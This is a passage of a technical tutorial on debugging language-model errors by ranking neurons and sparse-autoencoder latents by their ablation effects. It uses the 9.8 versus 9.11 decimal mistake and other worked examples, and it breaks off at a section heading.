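# Debugging model outputs with importance rankings of latent dimensions

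## What an importance ranking of latent dimensions is

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers in between. An importance ranking sorts those numbers, or features that researchers have extracted from them, by how much the output changes when someone removes each one and reruns the network. People debugging language models use these rankings to try to find which parts of the model's internal representation produced a bad answer.

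Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, often picks 9.11 when asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The common explanation is that models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of number errors, traces this kind of mistake to 9.11 often being split into the three tokens "9", "." and "11". A model that compares the last tokens as whole numbers would pick 9.11 because 11 is greater than 8.

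The token explanation is plausible, but it can't be complete. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) put the question to this model in several prompt formats. The model was always wrong in a "Q: ... A:" format and always right in a plainer format ending in "Answer:", though the decimals were the same. It also got 8.7 versus 8.12 right in both formats, where the token explanation predicts the same mistake. (Each format was tried a thousand times, but the repeats add little evidence. The model ran at temperature 0, where it always picks its most probable token, so repeating a prompt should mostly return the same answer.) Some internal features that vary with the format seem to change the answer, and the debugging task is to identify them.

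### From tokens to an output score

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It converts each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and sends the vectors through 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes each position separately. Both steps read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back, so each position has a running total, called the residual stream, that all the layers share. Later papers usually credit this idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

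An activation is the value of one of a model's internal coordinates at a particular token position in a particular input. The same coordinate might be 0.2 at the token "9" and 6.1 at the token "11", so a statement about an activation means little without the input and position.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. The model does this at every position to predict the next token.

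The answers 9.8 and 9.11 share their first two tokens and diverge at the third, which is either "8" or "11". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "11" has a logit of 14.0 at that position and "8" has 12.5. The difference, 1.5, can serve as the output score, the single number that represents the failure. The log-probabilities also differ by 1.5, because log-softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, so "11" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as "8". A negative score would mean that "8", the correct token, is more probable.

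Since the layers only add to the residual stream, the logits are a sum of direct contributions, one per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Ranking components by their direct contributions misses indirect effects. For example, a feature in layer 10 can matter mostly through what layers 11 to 32 compute from it. Removing the feature and rerunning the rest of the model gives a measure that includes both its direct and indirect effects.

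### Which features to remove

Neurons are the obvious dimensions to rank, but they are awkward to use because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

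A network can represent three concepts with two neurons by using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron contributes to all three. Setting it to zero removes the first concept and changes the other two, so the damage to the output doesn't show which concept mattered. The overlap lets the network represent more concepts than it has neurons, with little interference as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

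A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + ...

"Latent dimension" covers anything one might rank, whether a raw coordinate, a neuron or a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE approximates the original vector h, always with some error, as a constant b plus a weighted sum of dictionary entries. Each entry is a latent with a decoder direction d and an activation z, which is its weight in the sum. Nearly all the activations are zero on any given token. The SAE that Sandoval used on Llama has 32,768 latents and keeps 50 of them active at a time. Retraining can change the dictionary, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether a feature's effect survives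 a switch to an SAE with another random seed.

### Ablation and the ranking

Ablating a latent dimension means replacing its activation with another value, such as zero, its average or its value on a different input, and rerunning the model from that point. Zero-ablating an SAE latent means subtracting z times d from the residual stream at each position and leaving everything else alone, including the part of the vector that the SAE failed to capture. Steering is a related practice that adds a multiple of d and, unlike zero-ablation, requires choosing a strength.

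The ablation effect is the output score before the ablation minus the score after it. An importance ranking is the list of latent dimensions sorted by this effect, or by a gradient-based estimate of it that takes less compute. To continue with invented values, suppose the score starts at 1.5 and there are four latent dimensions.

| Latent | Score after ablation | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.2 |
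| B | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 2.1 | −0.6 |

A supported the wrong answer most. D has a negative effect because removing it moves the model further towards 9.11. D was therefore supporting 9.8, so a fix for the model should keep or strengthen it. Sorting by absolute size would rank D second, which is useful for finding the dimensions that matter but a bad way to choose which ones to remove.

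Removing any one of the four dimensions alone doesn't flip the answer. Removing A and B together would bring the score to −0.1 if their effects added up. Often they don't, because two dimensions can carry the same information or later layers can make up for the loss (self-repair).

A ranking also depends on which outputs it is computed from. A ranking for a single wrong answer may have little in common with one that averages effects over many inputs. A latent that raises the score by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, but could still be the whole reason for one failure. Something similar happens in image classifiers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found units that mattered a lot for particular classes of image and little for overall accuracy. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier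 Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from the classifier AlexNet and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's list of guesses. Removing one group in a middle layer made the correct class fall nearly 300 places for bookcases, while no group made it fall more than 60 for juncos, a kind of bird.

Someone trying to explain one bad answer should start with a ranking for that answer. An average over a hundred similar failures can later help show whether they share a cause.

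### Active, correlated, causal

A latent can be active when the model makes a mistake, and it can correlate with that mistake across many inputs. The mistake can also depend on the latent, meaning that changing the latent changes the output. Only an intervention such as ablation tests for dependence, and much of the published work on finding features stops at activity or correlation.

Sandoval encountered this with the decimals. In the failing format, tokens from the prompt's template took up 75.6 percent of the attention output in layer 10, against 59.4 percent in the working format. The paper concludes that this difference was a symptom rather than a cause, because moving the share between 40 and 60 percent had no effect on the error. I think this is suggestive but not conclusive, since the range as described stops well short of 75.6 percent.

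Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, imagine a network with two coordinates that always hold the same value, where the output uses only the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. No amount of ordinary data would reveal this, because the two values are always equal there.

Guo and colleagues give an example from a real model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, which completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked SAE latents with a statistical method that uses only how activations vary with the behaviour, then ablated them. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, even though it altered the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd-ranked latent. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to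 0.403. This is an ablation effect of about −0.14 in log-probability, meaning the latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer.

They picked the example after seeing the overall results, so it is weak evidence on its own. The wider comparison covers four models. Among ablations that had an effect, gradient estimates got its direction right in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression fitted to activations) did so in 17 to 35 percent. Part of the gap comes from the setup, since the probe saw only the final token position and a prediction of zero counted as a miss. But missing what happens at other positions is still a fault in a tool for choosing what to ablate.

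The choice of criterion can change a study's main finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), selecting neurons with a gradient-based score gave a robust result for Chinese but not for English. When neurons were selected by activation size instead, both languages passed in seven of nine models.

The number-comparison experiments in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) show a clear case of dependence. Given 3 and 10, a model should answer 10. Inserting activations from a run on 60 and 10 into the run on 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, not 60. The inserted activations evidently represented "the first number is larger" rather than the number itself, and the output changed accordingly.

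Lists based on activity or correlation are still a decent way to find candidates. They become importance rankings only when someone measures, or at least estimates, how removing each candidate changes the output.

### Where the idea comes from

Neurologists reasoned this way long before artificial networks existed. In 1861 Paul Broca reported a lesion in the left frontal lobe of a patient who could say little more than one syllable, and he inferred that the region served speech. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads whose removal makes language models answer like people with Broca's aphasia (halting speech) or Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense). Across 13 pairs of such lesions, the two kinds shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance, so a lesion that produces a distinctive symptom does not necessarily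 identify a separate mechanism.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied the approach to individual units in image classifiers. They clamped a unit's activation to a fixed value and measured how much performance dropped. They also borrowed a selectivity index from neuroscience, which is the difference between a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A score of 1 means the unit responds to only one class. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers had both paid a lot of attention to such units.

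Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on small photographs, where the negative relationship came mostly from early layers. Hayne and colleagues later offered a partial explanation. In four image networks, the group of units whose removal did the most damage was both highly selective and highly active, and selectivity alone doesn't distinguish those units from many that hardly matter.

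In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (2022), Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues used a different method. They built a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with tables of conditional probabilities, as a simplified model of an image classifier. Each variable was a feature extracted from one of the classifier's layers, with its range divided into intervals. They then shifted one feature at a time into a neighbouring interval, measured how much the probabilities of the samples changed, and converted the changes into weights that sum to one.

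In Alshareef and colleagues' worked example with six features, the weights run from about 0.14 to 0.19, when equal importance would give each feature 0.17. The weights are nearly equal, although the underlying changes differ by a factor of three, because the conversion formula compresses the differences. A bigger problem is that the method doesn't perturb the classifier itself, a deep neural network (DNN). Alshareef and colleagues concede that their scheme "does not relate latent features with the DNNs' decisions". It ranks features by their place in a statistical model of the activations, which falls far short of explaining why the classifier gave a wrong answer.

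### The procedure in order

Debugging with an ablation ranking takes seven steps.

1. Define the failure. Pick an output score that is high when the model goes wrong, such as the logit of "11" minus the logit of "8".
2. Choose the dimensions: neurons or SAE latents, and at which layers and token positions.
3. Rank them by ablation effect or by an estimate of it.
4. Check for redundancy by ablating dimensions in groups, since two copies of the same feature can each look harmless to remove.
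5. Test whether the top dimensions really cause the failure, using inputs that played no part in the ranking and comparing against random dimensions.
6. Diagnose. A ranking is a list of index numbers, and someone has to work out what they stand for. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released a written description of every neuron, which gives a first guess.
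7. Repair the model or the prompt, then try the repair on neighbouring cases. Sandoval fixed 9.8 versus 9.11 by transplanting layer 10's attention output from the working format into the failing one. The same transplant did nothing for 10.9 versus 10.11.

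## Defining the failure and choosing the dimensions to rank

Before computing a ranking, the investigator has to choose a number to measure the failure and decide which parts of the model to remove. Either choice can reverse the ranking.

### Scores for a single wrong token

The obvious score for a wrong answer, its probability, has the drawback that it also depends on every other token the model might have produced. In the invented example from before, the logits were 14.0 for "11" and 12.5 for "8". If we add a third candidate, "10", at 13.0, and the rest of the vocabulary is negligible, softmax gives probabilities of 0.63 for "11", 0.14 for "8" and 0.23 for "10".

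Suppose three latents are active. E adds 2.0 to the logits of both "11" and "8", perhaps because it represents that the answer should be one of the two numbers in the question. F adds 1.0 to the logit of "11" only. G subtracts 1.2 from the logit of "8". The table shows the ablation effect of each latent under five output scores.

| Output score | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "11" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
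| Probability of "11" | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Log-probability of "11" | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Logit of "11" minus logit of "8" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Highest wrong logit minus logit of "8" | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

E ranks first on the three scores for "11" alone and last on the two that compare it with "8". Removing E stops the model from answering 9.11, but it then answers 9.10, and the probability of the right token falls from 0.14 to 0.06. A repair based on the first three rows would therefore replace one wrong answer with another. The first row also omits G, although G does more than F to keep the model from giving the right answer.

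A second problem with probabilities is that the same change in logits moves them less when they are near 0 or 1. With only two candidates, lowering the logit difference from 1 to −1 reduces the wrong token's probability from 0.73 to 0.27, while lowering it from 7 to 5 reduces the probability only from 0.999 to 0.993. A latent that lowers the logit difference by 2 in both cases gets an effect of 0.46 in one and 0.006 in the other, so an average over many prompts mostly reflects the prompts where the model was undecided. Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't help when the wrong token's probability starts near 1.

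The logit difference avoids both problems, but it ignores all other tokens. If an ablation makes the model write nonsense, the difference can shrink towards zero and make the ablation look successful. The last row of the table is a classification margin, here the score of the strongest wrong answer minus that of the right one. It correctly gives E a negative effect because "8" is further from being the top answer without E. However, the strongest wrong answer can change between the two runs, so the effect may compare "11" before the ablation with "10" after it. For a specific confusion such as 9.11 for 9.8, the logit difference is the best default, with the probabilities of both tokens reported next to it.

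Other scores suit other purposes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, asked Google's Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and scored the logit of the correct letter minus the mean logit of the 25 wrong ones. This measures how well the model knows the letter. It would be a poor way to find out why the model says "C" when it should say "K", since a latent that adds 2.5 to "C" moves the mean by only 0.1. (They also use the opposite sign for effects, so a negative value in their plots marks a latent that supported the right letter.)

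Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used a score with no particular answer in it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after an ablation:

KL = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the original probability of a token, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so ranking by it has the same drawback as sorting effects by absolute size. In the example above, it is 0.44 for E, 0.12 for F and 0.11 for G. KL divergence was enough for Timkey and van Schijndel, who wanted to know which parts of a model matter at all.

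### Whole completions and paired contrasts

Many failures don't come down to one token. A model might flatter the user or invent a citation, and there may be no single position where the answer goes wrong. The natural score is then the log-probability of the whole completion, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it:

log P(completion | prompt) = Σ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

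On its own, this has the same fault as the probability of a single token, but worse. In a completion of 200 tokens, perhaps a dozen relate to the failure. A latent that helps the model write grammatical English will affect nearly all 200, so it will rank near the top.

A paired contrast fixes this by using the log-probability of a bad completion minus that of a good completion of the same prompt. Whatever supports both equally drops out, as E did. Any opening the two completions share drops out exactly, so for 9.8 and 9.11 the tokens "9" and "." contribute nothing.

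Summing log-probabilities over tokens penalises longer completions. Suppose the bad completion has 5 tokens and a total log-probability of −4, and the good one has 20 tokens and a total of −12. The totals favour the bad completion by 8, but the per-token averages favour the good one, at −0.6 against −0.8. The total has the clearer meaning, since the difference between two totals measures how much more often the model would produce one exact text than the other. Choosing pairs of similar length mostly avoids the problem.

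Both completions should come from the model itself. A good answer written by hand will differ from the model's bad answer in vocabulary, punctuation and tone as well as in quality. The model will give the handwritten answer a low probability for reasons unrelated to the failure, and latents for style will fill the top of the ranking. A handwritten answer can also take the model through internal states it would never reach by itself.

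In practice, this means sampling the same prompt many times at a temperature above 0 and sorting the results. With the probabilities above, about 7 samples in 50 would contain "8". If the model never gives a good answer, the next best option is to edit a bad one as little as possible and trust the resulting ranking less. OpenAI researchers used paired completions in one of the later worked cases.

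The same principle applies to inputs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one and striped in the other. They checked whether the latents they had matched to "striped" activated. A latent might correlate with stripes across thousands of photographs because striped birds tend to sit in a certain kind of tree. The pairs are meant to rule that out, but they test only what a latent responds to.

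### Raw coordinates and neurons

The simplest dimensions to rank are the coordinates of the residual stream. They need no extra training, and together they make up the whole vector, so ranking them leaves nothing out. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them in four language models from 2018 and 2019 (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), each with 768 coordinates per token.

"All Bark and No Bite" measures how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each contribution can be calculated separately. Over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, a single coordinate contributed more than 99 percent of the total in the tenth and eleventh layers of XLNet. Such coordinates dominate because their values are so large. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averages 180, while the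 others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The paper calls these coordinates rogue dimensions.

They then set each coordinate in the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions, which dominated cosine similarity, hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, so a coordinate's size gives some clue to its importance. But sorting XLNet's coordinates by activation would have put one with almost no effect at the top of the list. Rogue dimensions mostly respond to full stops and to the first position in the text.

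The effect of ablating a coordinate shows which of the two kinds it is. But because of superposition, most people debugging a wrong answer would learn little from hearing that it depends on coordinate 667.

Neurons do somewhat better. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which creates some pressure during training for concepts to align with individual neurons. Using neurons also doesn't require training a dictionary. Researchers who work with learned features now treat neurons as a serious alternative. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that traces circuits through neurons as a warning that learned dictionaries are not the only faithful basis. However, a neuron can have several meanings, and a high ranking often doesn't show which one was responsible.

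### How an SAE divides up the vector

An SAE trades completeness for readability. It consists of an encoder, which computes the activations z from the model's vector h, and a decoder, which builds an approximation ĥ from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and multiplying it by h gives every latent a raw score. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero. In the oldest design σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores. The columns of W_dec are the decoder directions d, so the second equation is the weighted sum of dictionary entries from the introduction. Training minimises

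‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and S is a penalty for using many latents, usually the sum of the activations. A larger λ gives sparser activations and a worse reconstruction. TopK needs no penalty, because k already fixes the number.

No latent represents any of the reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much this error matters in GPT-2 Small. It compares the effect of replacing the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction to the effect of setting the stream to zero. The reconstruction recovered 91.5 percent of the performance lost by zeroing with 768 latents, and 97.8 percent with 49,152. Zeroing the whole stream does about as much damage to a model as any intervention can, so these percentages make the SAE look better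 than it is.

A reconstruction error ε that is small on average can still be the main cause of one failure. This is easy to check by removing ε, rerunning the model and ranking the effect alongside those of the latents. If ε ranks near the top, the explanation probably lies outside the dictionary and won't appear in the ranking of latents.

Splitting can also push an explanation down the ranking. Larger dictionaries tend to divide a broad feature into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite an early case in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Splitting may not matter on a single prompt, since the narrow latent that fits the prompt takes the full effect, but it lowers averages across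 prompts. If a feature with an effect of 1.2 splits into three latents that are each active on a third of the failing prompts, each one averages 0.4 and ranks below an unrelated latent with a steady effect of 0.5.

Absorption is more misleading. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent, 6510, that looked like a detector for words starting with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short". Another latent, 1085, was active on that word instead and seemed to represent only the word "short". When they ablated the latents one by one on that token, 1085 had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the first letter.

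Ablating 1085 had a large effect because its direction contains a small "starts with S" component. The direction overlaps with that concept only about a fifth as much as 6510's does, but 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the concept to the residual stream. When they removed this component from 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. Someone reading the original ranking would have concluded that the model relied on the identity of the word, when it was using the first letter.

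This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present with strength 1. Two separate latents need activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce its penalty by merging the two directions into one latent and keeping the general latent inactive whenever the specific one is active. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but merged features when one occurred only together with another.

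The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where one absorbing latent clearly outweighs all others. Anyone reading a ranking should therefore check both the texts that most activate a top latent and what its direction does on the failing prompt.

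### One dictionary among many

Splitting and absorption would be less of a problem if every training run produced the same dictionary. Early evidence was encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, based on two seeds at several layers and sparsity settings.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that many latents change with the random seed. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 30 percent of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents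 on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. With nine seeds of the smaller SAE, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one SAE.

Some of the latents that one SAE learned and the other lacked were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose attribute the greater stability in earlier results to smaller dictionaries and to the use of ReLU SAEs, which agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did.

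*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this look less alarming. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent in one SAE had a similar latent in about 75 percent of the others. (Their dictionaries were an eighth of the size of the one for Llama, and they compared only decoder directions, so the 75 percent isn't directly comparable with the 30 percent.) Most latents recurred in nearly every SAE, and a separate group recurred in almost none. Removing latents from the second group had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for these latents being active less often.

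The unstable latents also lay in much the same region of the vector space in every run. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently, which would make the latents' combined effect more reproducible than that of any single latent. This is a reason to ablate such latents as a group.

The unstable latents were mostly triggered by surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, against 11 percent for stable latents. Such latents matter little over a large body of text, but they may matter for debugging. A model that gets 9.11 wrong in one prompt format and right in another may well be failing because of a surface detail.

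The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary, not just the seed. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAE latents are neither a complete list of features nor indivisible. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already had an equivalent, while others improved it because they added something the smaller SAE was missing. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but an SAE with 768 had no latent close to it.

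To test whether SAE latents are indivisible, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the pieces leave much of them unexplained. Still, if the Einstein latent tops the ranking for a wrong answer about a German chemist, the ranking measures the effect of the whole latent and doesn't show whether "science" or "Germany" caused the error.

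The most damaging evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each captured around 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. TopK recovered 43 percent, which counts against avoiding it because of its seed dependence.

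One experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown, compared normally trained SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay near their random starting points. The constrained versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normally trained SAEs. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its residents speak French, the constrained versions scored 0.73 and the normally trained SAEs 0.72.

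This is less damning than it sounds, because "near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance captured dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to around 0.6. A score of 0.6 from random directions is still high enough to cast doubt on treating a successful edit as proof that a latent is real. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

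Klotz and colleagues report that their paired-image score separates trained SAEs from untrained ones where older measures fail, although an SAE with entirely random weights is a weaker baseline than one trained around random directions. In their tests, larger dictionaries matched human labels better but responded less reliably when the labelled attribute changed, and the paper recommends moderate sizes.

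Even within one dictionary, a latent that is active on a text may be inactive on a paraphrase of it. Huang and colleagues measured how often latents stay active under paraphrase. For rare latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the rate fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size barely affected the rate.

The cause is the cutoff at k = 128. One rare latent ranked 128th on the original sentence and 155th on the paraphrase, so its activation fell from a small positive number to zero even though the meaning hadn't changed. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 percent of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6 percent. The problem was much milder in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where rare latents survived more than 90 percent of paraphrases, so its severity seems to depend heavily on the model. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text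 before applying the SAE, which someone debugging a model would not do. Anyone who reruns a ranking on a reworded prompt and finds a top latent missing should check whether it fell just below the cutoff before concluding that the failure has a different cause.

Defenders of SAEs can answer most of these criticisms by pointing out that a dictionary doesn't have to be the true one to help with a diagnosis, and several of the critics agree. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

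The effect of ablating a direction is a fact about the model. If subtracting a direction from the residual stream makes the model answer 9.8, it does so whether or not an SAE trained with another seed would have found that direction. Claims about the dictionary as a whole can change with the seed, so "three features cause this error" may become five, and "no latent represents the prompt format" may only mean that this SAE didn't learn one. A later section covers resampling the data and retraining the SAE, which show how much of a ranking stays the same.

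### Which layer and which position

The last choice is which layer and token position to intervene at. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents at the token whose first letter the model had to name. These ablations had very little effect past layer 17, because attention had already copied the letter to the final position, where the model writes its answer. If we ranked latents at the original token in layer 20, they would all look unimportant. Ranking latents at the final position in the first few layers would also be a mistake, because that position doesn't yet contain the information.

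Ablating a latent at every position avoids missing its effect, but effects at different positions can cancel. Suppose a latent contributes 0.8 to the wrong answer at the token "11" and −0.7 at the word "Answer". If the two effects add, removing the latent everywhere shows a total contribution of roughly 0.1, and the latent ranks near the middle of the list. It makes sense to ablate at all positions first to find a promising layer, then repeat the ranking in that layer one position at a time.

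With paired completions, latents can be ablated over the prompt alone or over the completions as well. Attention only carries information forward, so the prompt activations are identical for the good and bad completions. Ablating only there makes the same change in both cases, so the results are directly comparable, but it misses anything that goes wrong after the model starts writing. Including the completions can reveal those failures, though a latent that is active only in the bad completion may simply represent the bad text the model has already produced.

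Late layers have a similar drawback. Close to the output, the top-ranked latents tend to be ones that directly promote the wrong token. If the model wrongly wrote "11", finding a latent for writing "11" doesn't explain why. In early layers, latents mostly describe the input, and their effects pass through so many later steps that a large effect is little help in locating the error. Middle layers are the usual compromise. Paulo and Belrose give a small extra reason to prefer them, since the overlap between seeds was roughly constant there and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. But an SAE on layer 12 can only show the information available to later layers, not a mistake that the model first makes in layer 20.

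## Computing the ranking

Once the investigator has chosen an output score, a layer and a set of token positions, computing an exact ranking of SAE latents is simple but slow.

1. Run the model on the failing prompt. Store the output score and the residual stream at the chosen layer.
2. Feed the stored stream to the SAE to get each latent's activation z at each position.
3. Pick one latent and a replacement value r. At every chosen position, add (r − z)d to the residual stream, where d is the latent's decoder direction. With r = 0, this is zero-ablation.
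4. Run the remaining layers on the edited stream and record the new score.
5. Subtract the new score from the original one to get the ablation effect. Undo the edit and return to step 3 with the next latent.

As before, the edit leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, since every effect would otherwise include the damage from losing it.

Step 4 takes the most compute because it needs a forward pass for every latent. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe work at OpenAI with SAEs of about two million latents, where they considered exact ablation too compute-intensive. At an assumed 100 passes per second, ablating every latent for a single prompt would take five and a half hours.

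Zero-ablation can skip inactive latents, since removing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing. The Llama SAE from the introduction keeps 50 latents active per token, so a prompt of 25 tokens has at most 1,250 latents to test, which would take about 13 seconds at the same speed. An exact ranking is therefore often practical for one short prompt. This shortcut doesn't work for mean ablation, which also changes inactive latents. It also wouldn't have helped Dupre la Tour and Mossing, because they define a latent's value as the projection of the whole residual stream onto its direction, and that projection is almost never exactly zero.

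### A toy model with four latents

Suppose the output score for a wrong answer is

score = 3a + 2 max(b, c) − d

where the letters are the activations of four latents (so d isn't a decoder direction here). The score uses only the larger of b and c, so either one can stand in for the other. On the failing prompt a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.9 and d = 1, which gives a score of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

| Latent | Score after zero-ablation | Ablation effect |
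|---|---|---|
| a | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 |
| b | 3 + 1.8 − 1 = 3.8 | 0.2 |
| c | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| d | 3 + 2 − 0 = 5 | −1 |

Latent b looks minor because c replaces it almost completely after removing b alone. The individual effects add up to 2.2, although the score is 4. Only removing b and c together reveals the missing 1.8.

Now suppose a averages 0.8 over a large set of prompts and d averages 0. Replacing a with its mean gives a score of 2.4 + 2 − 1 = 3.4, so its effect is 0.6. The effect of d is still −1. Ranked by absolute size, d therefore comes first under mean ablation, instead of a as under zero-ablation.

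Both orders are correct. Latent a contributes 3 points to the wrong answer here, but 2.4 on a typical prompt, so it does little to set this prompt apart. Latent d is normally off, and here it counts against the wrong answer. Zero-ablation is better for finding what the wrong answer depends on, and mean ablation for finding why this prompt differs from others.

### What to put in place of the activation

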